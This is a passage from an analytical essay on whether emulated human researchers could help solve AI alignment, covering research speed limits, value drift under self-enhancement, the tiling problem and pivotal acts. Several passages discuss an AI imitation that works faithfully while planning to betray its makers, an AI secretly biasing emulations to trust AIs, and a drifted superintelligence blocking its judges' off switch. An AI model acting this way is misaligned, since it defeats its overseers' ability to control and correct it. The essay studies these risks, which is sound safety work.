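But a fast researcher still has to wait for the world. Gwern explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If a fraction p of the work speeds up by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

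1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

An alignment researcher might spend 60 per cent of a project thinking and writing code, and the other 40 per cent waiting for AI models to train. Running her at five times human speed would get the project done 1.9 times as fast, and even infinite speed would get it done only 2.5 times as fast. A theorist who spends 95 per cent of the time thinking would gain much more, finishing about 4.2 times as fast at five times human speed and 20 times as fast at infinite speed.

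It hardly matters for experimental work whether emulations run at five times human speed or five million times. Theorists, programmers and mathematicians would benefit from the higher speeds, but someone testing a drug on patients would gain very little. Much of today's alignment research consists of training models and seeing what they do, so it is more like a drug trial than one might expect. It also needs chips, and the emulations would already be using a million of them.

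Gwern raises another problem that speed would not solve, which is that research is partly social. People find their mistakes by explaining and defending their work to others, while isolated groups tend to pursue dead ends and convince themselves of bad ideas. Fifty copies of one person would be especially prone to this because they would start with the same education, favourite ideas and blind spots. An argument that convinced one of them would probably convince the others. Fifty different people would do better, but the team would have to scan fifty brains.

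### Would a century be enough?

Commenters in the 2023 debate disagreed sharply about whether more time would help. One, apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote that faster alignment researchers would not be enough for victory, but that emulations who were also made smarter might be. Someone replied that ordinary researchers with a hundred years could surely solve alignment, if it can be solved. The first commenter guessed that the researchers would instead pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone at the end of the hundred years.

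There is a reasonable argument for this pessimism. Time helps most in fields where people can find out that they are wrong, as when a bridge falls down or another mathematician finds a gap in a proof. It has helped less in philosophy, where people still disagree about free will after more than two thousand years. Nobody can safely test a method for controlling a superintelligence by building one and seeing whether it takes over, so researchers have to rely partly on arguments about what would happen. If they can't tell good arguments from bad ones, another fifty years may only make them more confident.

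Yudkowsky has made related arguments under his own name. In a comment on LessWrong's page *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he gives an example of experts who he thinks fooled themselves. He writes that in 2020 the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy expected AGI around 2050, and he asks how anyone could have trained an AI to tell Open Philanthropy honestly if the foundation's reasoning was groundless. A user called Buck replied that this was unfair, because the report in question had given a 15 per cent chance of AGI before 2036. People still disagree about whether the foundation made a bad mistake, which rather supports Yudkowsky's point that such mistakes are hard to recognise.

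One reply in the 2023 debate was that the outcome depends on who the researchers are. The average alignment researcher might settle for a bad answer, but the most careful tenth of them, or many copies of Yudkowsky alone, might not. This is a fair point, because whoever ran the project could choose whom to copy. A hundred years of work might go very differently if the researchers kept looking for flaws in their own ideas than if they wanted to be finished.

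The project may have only a handful of people to choose from, because it needs someone who is willing, trustworthy and among the best alignment researchers in the world. Current scanning methods kill the person, and jbash expected any volunteer to be unusual and possibly a fanatic. Others disagreed. One pointed out that 31 climbers died on Nanga Parbat before anyone reached the summit, and argued that some sane people will risk their lives for something they care about. Another said they would probably volunteer if they were about to die of cancer anyway.

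Another commenter asked why anyone would have to build a superintelligence when the hundred years were up. The researchers could report that they had not found a safe method, which would be disappointing but not fatal. Disaster therefore requires them to be both wrong and confident enough to go ahead. The same commenter wondered how Yudkowsky could already know that most approaches would fail if a whole community could not work that out in a century. Perhaps he understands the problem better than they do, but then they could start by reading his work and would have the whole century to be persuaded by it.

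These replies seem right but incomplete. A careful group free to answer "not yet" would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it would also have to be able to wait. At five times human speed, a hundred subjective years last 20 calendar years, during which someone would have to prevent every other project from building a superintelligence first. Fifty emulations could do a hundred researcher-years of work in about five months, but each would have only two subjective years to think.

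The emulations might also find a good answer that nobody uses. jbash observed that the world already has a perfectly effective safety strategy, not building powerful AI, and that developers are ignoring it. Developers might ignore the emulations' advice too, particularly if it were expensive or slow to follow.

### The comparison with AI researchers

The case for emulations as extra researchers was stronger in 2023, when there were few researchers. Language models now write code and run experiments for alignment researchers, and they are vastly cheaper than emulations would be. djbinder estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. If future models need 100 chips each, the same chips could still run 200 copies. An AI can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at $40,000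 an hour, roughly a million times as much.

Emulations would therefore have to be better at something very important, most likely work that is hard to check. *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science, from conceptual research, where people have to judge ideas mainly by thinking about them. If an AI claims that a new training method makes models more honest, other researchers can repeat the experiment. If it argues that a design would stay safe at any level of intelligence, they have far fewer ways to check, so it matters more whether they can trust whoever made the argument.

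A trusted person's copy would have an advantage there, though perhaps a small one. djbinder doubts it would have any, because developers can examine a language model's workings in detail and will have tested it far more than anyone could test the first emulations. The essay also suggests that AI could do much of the empirical work first and use the results to make the conceptual work easier, leaving less for emulations to do.

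Some people hope to get the benefits of emulated researchers without scanning anyone. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* discusses training AIs to imitate researchers such as Yudkowsky. Developers would make several versions. These could catch one another's faults, because they would probably go wrong in different ways. The LessWrong user joshc defended a plan of this kind to Yudkowsky. In that plan, a simulated Yudkowsky that humans trust with tasks lasting a few months would help create one they could trust with longer tasks, and so on, until humans could trust the simulations with thousands of years of work.

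Yudkowsky compared the plan to having people with an IQ of 60 control people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to a government. He did not think anyone could train an AI to imitate him successfully without the AI becoming dangerous. joshc accepted that an imitation might become dangerous by default. It might, for example, do its six-month tasks faithfully while planning to betray its makers once they let it design its successor. But joshc thought that researchers could learn to detect and prevent this, and that this was most of the work left for humans.

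A real emulation of Yudkowsky would be safer in this respect. It would think like him because it had the structure of his brain, and nobody would have rewarded it for merely seeming to. But the researchers in the argument about the hundred years sincerely wanted to solve alignment and still got it wrong, and faithful copies of them could make the same mistake.

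## One emulation that makes itself more intelligent

If faithful copies of today's alignment researchers would repeat their mistakes, the obvious remedy is to make the copies smarter. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favour a similar approach. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They would first enhance human minds, perhaps by uploading, and let the smarter people who result work on alignment.

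In the boldest version of this idea, one well-meaning neuroscientist becomes a faithful emulation that learns normally, and then improves her own brain step by step until she is a superintelligence. If she still cares about humanity then, the world has a superintelligence aligned with humanity, although nobody worked out how to build one.

People were discussing this in the 1990s. In a mailing list message, *>H: Upgrading*, Yudkowsky (1999) discussed whether the first self-improving mind should be a human or an AI. He was not worried about a human one at the time, because he expected that uploading anybody would require a greater-than-human mind.

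### What she could change

The safest way for her to become more capable is to build better tools and leave her brain unchanged. Cole Wyeth, who defends a form of emulation in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, thinks an emulation could write its own software and stay aligned with the person it was copied from. Wyeth mainly means programs that work for reasons their author understands, such as a proof checker. A huge learned network would not qualify, because she would again be trusting an artificial mind. But biological people can use the same tools, and Wyeth doubts that tools alone would do much to close the gap with cheaper and less careful kinds of AI.

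Adding memory, which sounds almost as harmless, would change the synapses that do a brain's thinking, because the same synapses store its memories. The New Atlantis describes a transhumanist hope that people will outgrow their limits by upgrading their hardware and software, as one might upgrade a laptop, but a laptop keeps its memory separate from its processor. Even enlarging a person's working memory, the handful of items she can hold in mind at once, would mean altering the circuits she reasons with.

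She could also add neurons. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, so size probably matters, although among humans it predicts test scores only weakly. It would be hard to know where to connect the new cells. A scan shows how her existing neurons are wired but not how extra ones should be, and a child's brain takes many years of growth and experience to wire itself. The new neurons might do nothing useful until she had learned to use them, or they might give her seizures.

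Changing the emulation's learning rules would alter her more deeply. If her synapses changed more readily, she might learn a language in a week. But the same rules shape what she comes to enjoy, fear and care about, and the drugs that turned some Parkinson's patients into gamblers act on part of the same learning system. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay about enhancing people with brain implants, mentions a patient who could stimulate her own thalamus through an electrode, found the sensation erotic and neglected all her obligations to keep pressing the button. An emulation that could edit its own brain could stimulate itself far more effectively.

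The essay's author worries less about changes like this, because somebody who only presses a button poses little threat. The author worries more about changes that leave a mind as competent as before but with, for example, less empathy for outsiders.

The most extreme change an emulation could make to itself is a redesign. *A world of competing human emulations*, a reply to Wyeth, describes hypothetical minds that hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven, and that can split into several sub-personalities and merge again. Building such minds would mean abandoning the human brain's architecture. The emulation was expected to have human values because it worked like a human brain, and that reason would no longer apply.

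### How fast she could improve

Yampolskiy (2015) surveys types of self-improving software and analyses the limits that computation places on them. Whether improvement accelerates depends on how the time needed for each round compares with the one before. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later round takes 90 per cent as long as the last. The total time is then

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 years,

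however many rounds there are. If each round instead takes 10 per cent longer than the last, the tenth takes over two years and the fiftieth takes more than a century. Nobody knows which pattern an emulated brain would follow.

Greater intelligence cannot speed up some of the work in each round. If a change might make her callous or depressed after a year, somebody has to run the changed version for a subjective year to find out. At five times human speed, that takes 73 days. Testing a hundred such changes one after another would take 20 years.

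She could finish much sooner by skipping most of the testing. But she would still need to be confident that none of the changes had damaged her values, and it is hard to see what would justify that confidence without the tests.

### The 2010 dilemma

When inklesspen argued for emulation on LessWrong in March 2010, a commenter, apparently the contributor Vladimir Nesov, replied that it is very hard to make an emulation more intelligent bit by bit without affecting what it wants, because "we can't hold constant a concept (preference/values) that we don't understand".

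According to Nesov, this leaves two options. The emulation can put off almost all improvements until someone develops a theory of human values, or it can improve itself and let its values drift. A drifting emulation might eventually become wise enough to stop and protect its values, but by then it would have the wrong ones.

Another commenter added that making the edits safe would require knowing exactly what human values are and how to preserve them, and that researchers who knew this might as well build an aligned AI directly.

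Copying a person's decency without understanding it makes the dilemma worse, because the team would not know which synapses to leave unchanged to preserve it.

Still, people sometimes preserve things they don't understand. When surgeons remove a tumour near the language areas of the brain, they may keep the patient awake and talking. Before cutting, they stimulate each spot with a small current and leave it alone if the patient's speech falters. Nobody has a complete theory of speech, but the surgeons can tell when they are about to damage it.

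An emulation could use the same method with much better equipment. It could record every simulated neuron, try a change on a copy, and restart from a saved state if the change went badly. At djbinder's estimate of $40,000 an hour, testing one change for a subjective week at five times human speed would cost about $1.3 million. A thousand tests would cost $1.3 billion, which is a lot but not absurd for a project of this importance. If emulations are conscious, the failed tests would also harm people.

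Values are harder to test than speech. A patient who can no longer name a picture of a dog shows the damage immediately, but a person who would now betray her friends for control of a country might behave well for years because she never gets the chance. Testers would have to present her with rare and extreme temptations and convince her that they were real.

So Nesov's claim is too strong as a general rule. It is still a serious warning about values, though testing can protect those that show up in tests.

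### Wanting to keep one's values

A hopeful answer to the dilemma is that the emulation would itself try to preserve its goals as it became more intelligent. In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a goal-seeking system will usually resist changes to its goals, because it evaluates each change by its current goals.

Yudkowsky's usual illustration is Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want people to die and can foresee that he would kill some if he took it. For the same reason, a kind emulation should refuse an edit that would make it cruel.

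This argument works because Gandhi knows what the pill does. An emulation would more often consider a change meant to improve her concentration, without knowing its side effects. She might care about her values as much as Gandhi did and still lose them because she didn't know the change would affect them.

She might also knowingly accept a small loss. In 2012 the blogger Scott Alexander described a version in which someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1 per cent. He might accept, because he could do a lot of good with the money. But the first pill would leave him slightly less opposed to murder, which would make a second pill easier to accept, and a third easier still. He might never have agreed to take all the pills at once.

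It is easy to imagine an emulation doing this to herself while planning for a pandemic, when her distress at the number of deaths makes it hard to think. She turns the distress down by a tenth for the afternoon and gets more done. The next morning she has slightly less reason to turn it back up.

Omohundro's argument also implies that once she cares less about strangers, she will protect that indifference from being edited as firmly as she once protected her compassion. Nesov similarly argued in the 2010 discussion that a mind whose values have shifted has no reason to shift them back, so errors do not tend to cancel each other.

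*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more optimistic. It expects people to get better at keeping their values stable as they get better at introspection, meaning understanding their own minds. As people became more intelligent, they would see their biases and self-deceptions more clearly and could correct them. In its view, individuals could control their own drift much better than companies will control the drift of future AIs, because people have some access to their own minds.

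That access is not very good. In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. When the psychologists asked them why, nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

An emulation could do better by looking at records of its own neurons instead of guessing at its motives. But reading those records would require the same missing theory. The essay's author also admits having no good method yet for greatly increasing intelligence while preserving introspection.

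### The tiling problem

Even if the emulation knew exactly what it valued, it would still need a reason to trust a successor more intelligent than itself. It could not check every decision in advance, because the successor is supposed to think of things that the emulation cannot.

Researchers call this the tiling problem. According to *Tiling Agents*, a LessWrong reference page, an agent tiles when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The problem is to ensure that later versions keep goals similar to those of the first.

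Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an idealised case in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced their paper, describes agents whose decision systems approve building agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals. The most straightforward way to formalise this fails because of a theorem in logic.

Imagine a cautious agent that acts only when it can prove, in some logical system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. Before doing so, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Let φ be the statement that some particular action is safe, and write □φ for "T proves φ". The agent needs to prove

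□φ → φ

for every action that the successor might take. This looks trivial, since the agent already relies on T. But Löb's theorem says that T can prove □φ → φ only if T can prove φ itself. Here is why.

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ.
2. Make a new system, T*, by adding to T the assumption that φ is false.
3. In T*, φ is false, so □φ must be false too. T* therefore proves that T does not prove φ.
4. But if T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. So T* has proved that T* itself is consistent.
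5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So T* is inconsistent.
6. If assuming that φ is false contradicts T, then T proves φ.

The agent therefore cannot endorse all of its successor's proofs in advance. It can vouch for a conclusion only if T already proves it, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can act on its own. This is called the Löbian obstacle.

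The agent could get around it by giving the successor a weaker logical system, one that T can prove trustworthy. But the successor's successor would need an even weaker one, so each generation could prove less than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this in some settings. They did not solve the problem for agents that have to reason with probabilities, which includes any agent in the real world.

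Being more trusting causes a different problem. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows that in one formal model, simple approaches either cannot justify obviously safe rewrites or let an agent put off an important task forever. For example, an agent that has to press a button might put it off each day because it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses it.

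Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, suggests avoiding infinite sets. Physics implies that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information, and Hibbard proposes a logic for a finite universe that is both consistent and complete. This may remove the obstacle in principle, because an agent could settle any question about a finite system by checking every case. But there would be far too many cases to check in practice, since even a system of 300 on-off switches has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

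Humans trust their future selves without proof, and usually nothing terrible happens. Löb's theorem would not prevent an emulated human from likewise accepting a new version of herself because it had behaved well in a thousand tests.

She would lose the guarantee. The agent in the theorem has its goals written down and can read its own source code, yet it still struggles to justify trusting a smarter version of itself, and the emulation has neither advantage. Wyeth expects that emulations will eventually have to solve some form of the tiling problem, because human brains are inefficient and not built for rapid self-improvement. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* estimates about a 95 per cent chance that suitable mathematics exists, but only about a 10 per cent chance that people will find it before superintelligence arrives.

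### A hundred small steps

Without a proof, she has to accept some risk at every step, and small risks add up. Suppose that each change has a 1 per cent chance of damaging her values in a way that matters, and that she needs a hundred changes. The chance that her values survive all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Now suppose that she reviews every change before adopting it and catches nine errors in ten. The risk per step falls to 0.1 per cent, and her chance of success rises to

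0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

This is a big improvement, but if she needs a thousand changes instead of a hundred, her chance falls back to 0.37 even with the review. To have a 0.9 chance after a thousand changes, she would have to keep the risk of each change below about one in 9,500.

Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and the calculation makes two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that the errors are independent, so that surviving one change does not change her chance of surviving the next. But the 1 per cent may instead be the chance that her whole method is unsound. In that case the method works for every step or for none, and she has a 99 per cent chance of getting through all hundred. The second assumption is that errors are irreversible, which would be false if somebody could notice the damage and restore a backup.

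The risk from each change is also unlikely to stay the same. If it is 1 per cent for each of the first fifty changes and 3 per cent for each of the next fifty, because the later ones go deeper, her chance of success without a review falls to 0.13.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, propose a "Fundamental Theorem of Security": every security system eventually fails, and anyone whose system has not failed should "just wait longer". This is true if the risk per step is constant, because even with a 0.999 chance of avoiding failure at each step, the chance of never failing approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

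But it is not true if the risk falls quickly enough. Suppose the first change carries a 1 per cent risk, the second a quarter of that risk, the third a ninth of the first, and so on. Her chance of keeping her values then never falls below 98 per cent, however many changes she makes. The risk could fall this quickly if becoming more intelligent made her much better at checking the next change.

Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about whether the risk would rise or fall as the emulation became more intelligent. In the discussion under the MIRI update, one commenter feared that even the nicest human, made superintelligent and left running for millions of subjective years, might destroy everyone by accident. Another replied that such a mind would be far better than people at assessing risks and avoiding mistakes. That seems plausible for mistakes about the world, such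 as running a dangerous physics experiment, but less convincing for mistakes about values, because a mind whose values had already drifted would use its greater ability to protect the wrong values.

Her values could also drift gradually instead of failing suddenly. If each change moves them one small step in a random direction, then after n changes they will typically be √n steps from where they started, which is ten steps after a hundred changes and about 32 after a thousand. But if something closed a tenth of the gap after each change, they would typically stay within about 2.3 steps of the starting point, no matter how many changes she made. Even a weak correction helps a lot if it always pulls towards the original values.

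### Backups and unaltered judges

The natural source of such a correction is an earlier copy of herself. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* advises the emulation to change or replace small parts one at a time, with each new version mostly keeping the structure of the old one. An earlier version should examine each new one and be able to undo the change. Several versions could vote. The commenter considers making a new mind from scratch an extremely stupid way to improve oneself.

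Backups would be cheap compared with everything else. At 3.5 million gigabytes each, a hundred would fit on several million dollars' worth of hard disks. Judges would cost more, because each needs its own 20,000 chips while running.

The copies acting as judges would also change, since copies diverge once they are made, as Shulman (2010) observes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. A judge who spent ten years examining stranger and stranger versions of herself would no longer be the person who volunteered. The operators could avoid this by starting a fresh copy for every review. But that copy would know nothing about the last sixty changes, and might have to learn about them from a briefing written by the mind she was supposed to judge.

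Small steps help because the judge is nearly as intelligent as the version being judged. Another LessWrong commenter, writing about ways to make people more intelligent, argued that when the differences are small, nobody has to worry that the smarter version is hiding its drift. For example, a slightly better memory probably doesn't make a person much better at lying.

After a hundred steps, though, the difference between the first version and the latest is no longer small. Version 99 could understand version 100, but it would share nearly all of version 100's drift and might see nothing wrong. The original copy would have the right values but might barely understand version 100. The comment on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests a compromise where a very old version reports its judgement to an intermediate version that can still restart the process. If the old version noticed that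 its descendants had stopped caring about something, the intermediate one could investigate why.

Suppose the original copy catches nine errors in ten at the first step, but its success rate falls steadily to zero by the hundredth. The emulation's chance of keeping her values is then about 0.58, compared with 0.37 with no review and 0.90 if the copy caught nine errors in ten at every step.

All of this also requires the judges to keep control of the off switch. A superintelligence who disagreed with their verdict might be able to stop them from acting on it, and she would have a reason to if her values had drifted. The judges would have to refuse doubtful changes while they could still enforce the refusal.

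### Drift without any editing

Her values could change even if she never modified her brain. She would keep learning and having experiences, and at five times human speed she would live through fifty years in a decade. Wyeth expects an emulation to drift from its original over time unless someone acts to prevent it. To serve the original's goals, it would have to keep studying the original to learn what those goals were.

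In 2000, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio pooled 152 studies that tested the same people more than once, and their results give some idea of how much ordinary life changes personality. They measured stability by a correlation. A value of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank, so that the most conscientious person was still the most conscientious years later, and 0 would mean that the earlier ranking didn't help predict the later one. Over about seven years, the correlation was 0.54 for people of college age, 0.64 at thirty, and around 0.74 between fifty and seventy.

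Values seem fairly stable too. Taciano Milfont and colleagues surveyed several thousand New Zealand adults over three years and found that people's rankings relative to one another on each value mostly stayed the same.

Longer studies find more change. In 1950 Scottish teachers rated a group of fourteen-year-olds on six characteristics, such as perseverance and self-confidence. Mathew Harris and colleagues traced 174 of them at age seventy-seven and, in their main analysis, found no significant correlation between the two ages for any of the six. This result exaggerates the change, because fourteen-year-olds are still growing up and different people did the rating the second time. Another analysis, which allowed for differences between raters, found some stability in people's moods. Still, it would be rash to assume that a person stays much the same for a few hundred years.

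The direction of change is more encouraging, since decent people do not usually become cruel as they get older. In a later review of 92 samples, Roberts and colleagues found that people on average became more conscientious and emotionally stable, especially between twenty and forty.

But these people had bodies, and friends and colleagues who lived at the same speed, all of which a very fast emulation would lack. Wyeth mentions that an emulation could lose its alignment with its original if it were run 10,000 times faster than everything else until it went insane. At that speed, a one-minute phone call would feel like a week to the emulation. Its only real company would be other emulations, if there were any. Wyeth thinks a competent project would avoid this, which is easy to do by running the emulation more slowly.

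People also underestimate how much they will change. In a 2013 study of more than 19,000 adults, Jordi Quoidbach and colleagues asked some how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than slightly younger people predicted. An emulation that felt sure her values were settled might be making the same mistake.

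### Changes she would have wanted

Some changes in values are improvements rather than value drift. A man who grew up thinking that women should not vote might read some arguments, meet some women who disagreed with him, and change his mind. He would not want anyone to restore his old opinion from a backup.

Nesov's main opponent in the 2010 discussion relied on this, arguing that people's values have changed over their lives and over the centuries, and that many people want theirs to keep developing. The opponent added that making people smarter and seeing what they come to value might be the best way to find out what humans really want. Nesov answered that people could want a particular kind of progress, and that this wish could stay fixed. Someone can want to learn from good arguments without welcoming whatever a badly chosen edit produces.

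The argument continued in *Value Deathism*, a LessWrong discussion of whether people should accept that their descendants will have different values. One commenter pointed out that calling gradual drift "business as usual" is as much a value judgement as calling it unacceptable. Another was shocked that anyone would compare changing human values to the death of the universe. Both have a point, since a future with somewhat different tastes and customs could still be very good, but one in which nobody cared about suffering would not be.

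It can be hard to tell which changes the earlier self would endorse. The commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* worried that a kind mind might reason its way to a form of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whatever produces the most well-being overall. It might then conclude that it should use the matter in existing people's bodies to make a larger number of happier beings. Each step might look reasonable, without the emulation ever being careless or cruel. The essay's author replied that killing people is not particularly kind, so a mind that had developed from a kind one would probably not do it.

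The commenter suspected that most successes would involve a mind keeping a promise, such as one to help existing humans, whatever it later concluded about ethics. This approach would suit somebody with a record of keeping promises even after they became burdensome. An unaltered judge could also check whether the new version still intended to keep the promise, even if she couldn't follow its philosophy.

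An unaltered copy could also consider each change in values directly. If the new version explained its reasons and the copy agreed, that would be some evidence that the change was an improvement. But a much more intelligent mind might persuade the copy of almost anything. Agreement would be stronger evidence if several fresh copies heard the explanation separately and at least one of them also heard the best arguments against it.

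### Is the risk worth taking?

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* records a remark from the 2023 debate, apparently by Yudkowsky, that upgrading emulations is "not trivial" but that "I expect it to work". The commenter did not explain why, but one reason might be that the emulations need not become superintelligent. If they only need to be somewhat smarter than the best living researchers to solve alignment, ten careful changes may be enough, rather than a thousand. If each change had a 1 per cent risk of damaging their values, those values would survive all ten with probability 0.90, even without a review.

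But they would then have to do the alignment research, so the emulation would not be enough by itself. Having a single emulation improve itself all the way to superintelligence is a more ambitious plan and needs many more steps to go well.

Nesov's opponent in 2010 gave a different defence. The opponent conceded that it would be better to design an aligned AI from scratch if there were time, but said this might take too long, and that a small drift could be acceptable if the alternative is an unaligned superintelligence. This is a reasonable comparison of two bad options, but it depends on the drift being small, and the opponent agreed that nobody knew how likely that was.

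In 2026 djbinder questioned whether an emulated person would be a better starting point than an artificial mind. Minor chemical disturbances already change people's personalities, and making somebody much more intelligent would be a far larger intervention. djbinder thinks the effects of such changes would be very hard to interpret, probably harder than in an artificial system whose architecture the developers control.

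*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* takes the opposite view, that an enhanced human starts with human-friendly values and understands itself better than a language model does. The first advantage is real if the project chose the person well, but the second is doubtful. Engineers could stop either program at any moment and examine every connection, but developers can also try different architectures and training methods to make an artificial network easier to understand. The emulation's engineers would have to work with the brain they were given, and after enough deep changes they could no longer compare it with a normal human brain.

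## A small team of emulations and a pivotal act

A few emulations that only had to stop other people from building an unaligned superintelligence might not need to change their own brains at all, while an emulation that has to become a superintelligence may need hundreds of successful changes. But the team would still need a plan for stopping them and the means to carry it out when many developers don't want to stop.

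### What an act has to achieve

Yudkowsky's term "pivotal act" caught on only after 2020. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, most people picked it up from context and never read the definition. At first "pivotal" also covered catastrophes. Since late 2021, researchers have used it only for good events that settle the outcome or make a good one far more likely, as Arbital's *Pivotal act* explains.

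The encyclopedia illustrates this with a game in which someone deals cards from a deck until an ace appears. The aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for bad. A card that raised the share of aces that are red from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, even though the game would continue. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome but not pivotal.

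The term "pivotal act" is easy to apply too broadly. Someone with a grant for AI safety might justify writing about self-driving lorries by arguing that they cause unemployment, which slows growth, which makes countries hostile and leads them to race to build AI. Arbital lists proving the Riemann hypothesis among the achievements that would not count.

To end the danger, a pivotal act must have lasting effects. If factories could still make advanced AI chips, destroying all the existing ones would only delay the danger.

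Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. A team of emulations of trusted people seems to offer a way around this, because it might be both powerful and safe.

### Emulation as a task for an AI

In Arbital's best-known example involving emulations, an AI does the pivotal part, not the emulations. The AI can build molecular-scale machines, but its makers have prevented it from modelling human minds in much detail. They tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible, and it works out how to do this without simulating whole brains as tests. The operators then scan fifty researchers and run the emulations at 10,000 times human speed.

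Arbital counts this as pivotal because the researchers could work unhurriedly for centuries while everyone else was rushing. But they would still have to solve alignment and might fail, so this "would not of itself save the world" and does not meet the stricter standard of ending the danger.

The time the researchers had to think would depend on their lead over other developers. With a six-month lead, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would have 5,000 years. At five times human speed, which is about the most that current chips might allow, it would have two and a half years.

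The plan is attractive because nobody would have to teach the AI what people value. The instructions are purely technical, and the emulated people already have values. If a limited AI could create the emulations and do little else, it might be much safer to build than an AI that runs the world.

An AI built to produce the emulations would need extraordinary abilities, because it would have to solve scanning, functionalization and the computer hardware. Those abilities would also let it do many things its makers had not asked for. It might take an instruction to copy with "as little error as possible" literally, and keep acquiring computers to reduce an error that no longer mattered. If it had aims of its own, it could make the copies slightly more inclined to trust AIs like itself. The operators might never notice, since no set of tests covers every situation. If the AI were able to outwit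 every other laboratory, it could probably also outwit the laboratory that built it.

The operators would therefore have to trust an AI with an immensely powerful task before the first emulation existed. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asks only for an AI that can carry out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task" without mass death, not for perfect alignment. He thinks existing techniques are not on course to produce even that.

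Still, the plan might make the problem easier. Suppose the AI designed a general machine for copying living tissue, and the operators then switched the AI off. They could test the machine on small samples and then on increasingly complex animals, and scan a human only after copied mice remembered mazes the originals had learned. These tests would be good at catching accidental errors but worse at catching sabotage, because the AI could have designed the machine to alter whatever makes one person more trustworthy than another, and that may have no counterpart in a mouse.

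Even if everything worked, the copies would still have to solve the original alignment problem. An AI that could be trusted to copy brains might also be able to do alignment research itself, so using it to copy brains makes sense only if a copied brain is much easier for people to check than the AI's research.

### Emulations as the actors

In another version of the plan, human scientists make the emulations, which then try to end the danger themselves. Fifty unenhanced emulations running at five times human speed would cost as much as employing more than 40,000 professionals, and it is not obvious what the emulations could do that the professionals could not.

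A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), an essay by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who opposes planning such acts, described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a team with less of one needs more of the other. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no allies, and a ruler the whole world obeyed would need no technology. Any realistic plan needs some of both. Fifty human-level emulations would start with modest technical and political ability.

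A small team of emulations would probably do best at research, but developers could ignore the results. The exception would be a way to build aligned AI that was also cheaper than building the dangerous kind, which developers would adopt voluntarily. Fifty good researchers might find such a method without any enhancement, if one exists.

Persuasion depends more on calendar time. Emulations could draft a treaty overnight, but ministers would still read it at human speed. Copies of one gifted diplomat could negotiate with fifty governments at once, though after a week each would remember a different negotiation, and an organisation could do the same by hiring fifty diplomats. Emulations that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything would have a greater advantage, but they would need enhancement, and sensible people might refuse to talk to them.

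Emulations are better suited to verification. In the comments on Critch's follow-up essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a commenter, apparently Rob Bensinger of MIRI, suggested using AI to build fast emulations and running thousands of copies of the best thinkers, who would "keep tabs on the world's AGI progress" and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. The commenter liked this because it would be far less destructive than wrecking hardware everywhere.

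Human-level intelligence is enough for an inspector, who has to read training records, ask awkward questions and check a company's account against its electricity use. Copies of one careful person would at least start with the same standards. But a thousand of them, at 20,000 chips each, would need 20 million chips. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder expects the whole world to have about twice that many at the end of 2026, so the inspectors would use about half of the hardware they were meant to monitor. Bensinger's version presumably assumes that AI has first designed much better computers.

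The emulated inspectors would also need access to the company. A government can order the company to admit them, but it can then send human inspectors instead.

Enforcement is harder still, because some company or government will refuse inspection or build in secret. States can respond with courts, sanctions and, as a last resort, armies. A small team without a state's backing would need technology that no state could resist, and fifty human-level minds have no obvious way of developing it before the rest of the world's engineers do. Arbital lists human enhancement as a potential pivotal act if the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than anyone unenhanced. Emulations enhanced that much might invent such technology, but they would first have to modify their own minds without damaging their values.

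Human-level emulations could do a good deal with other people's permission, but very little of it would be decisive without that permission.

### Whether stronger AI comes first

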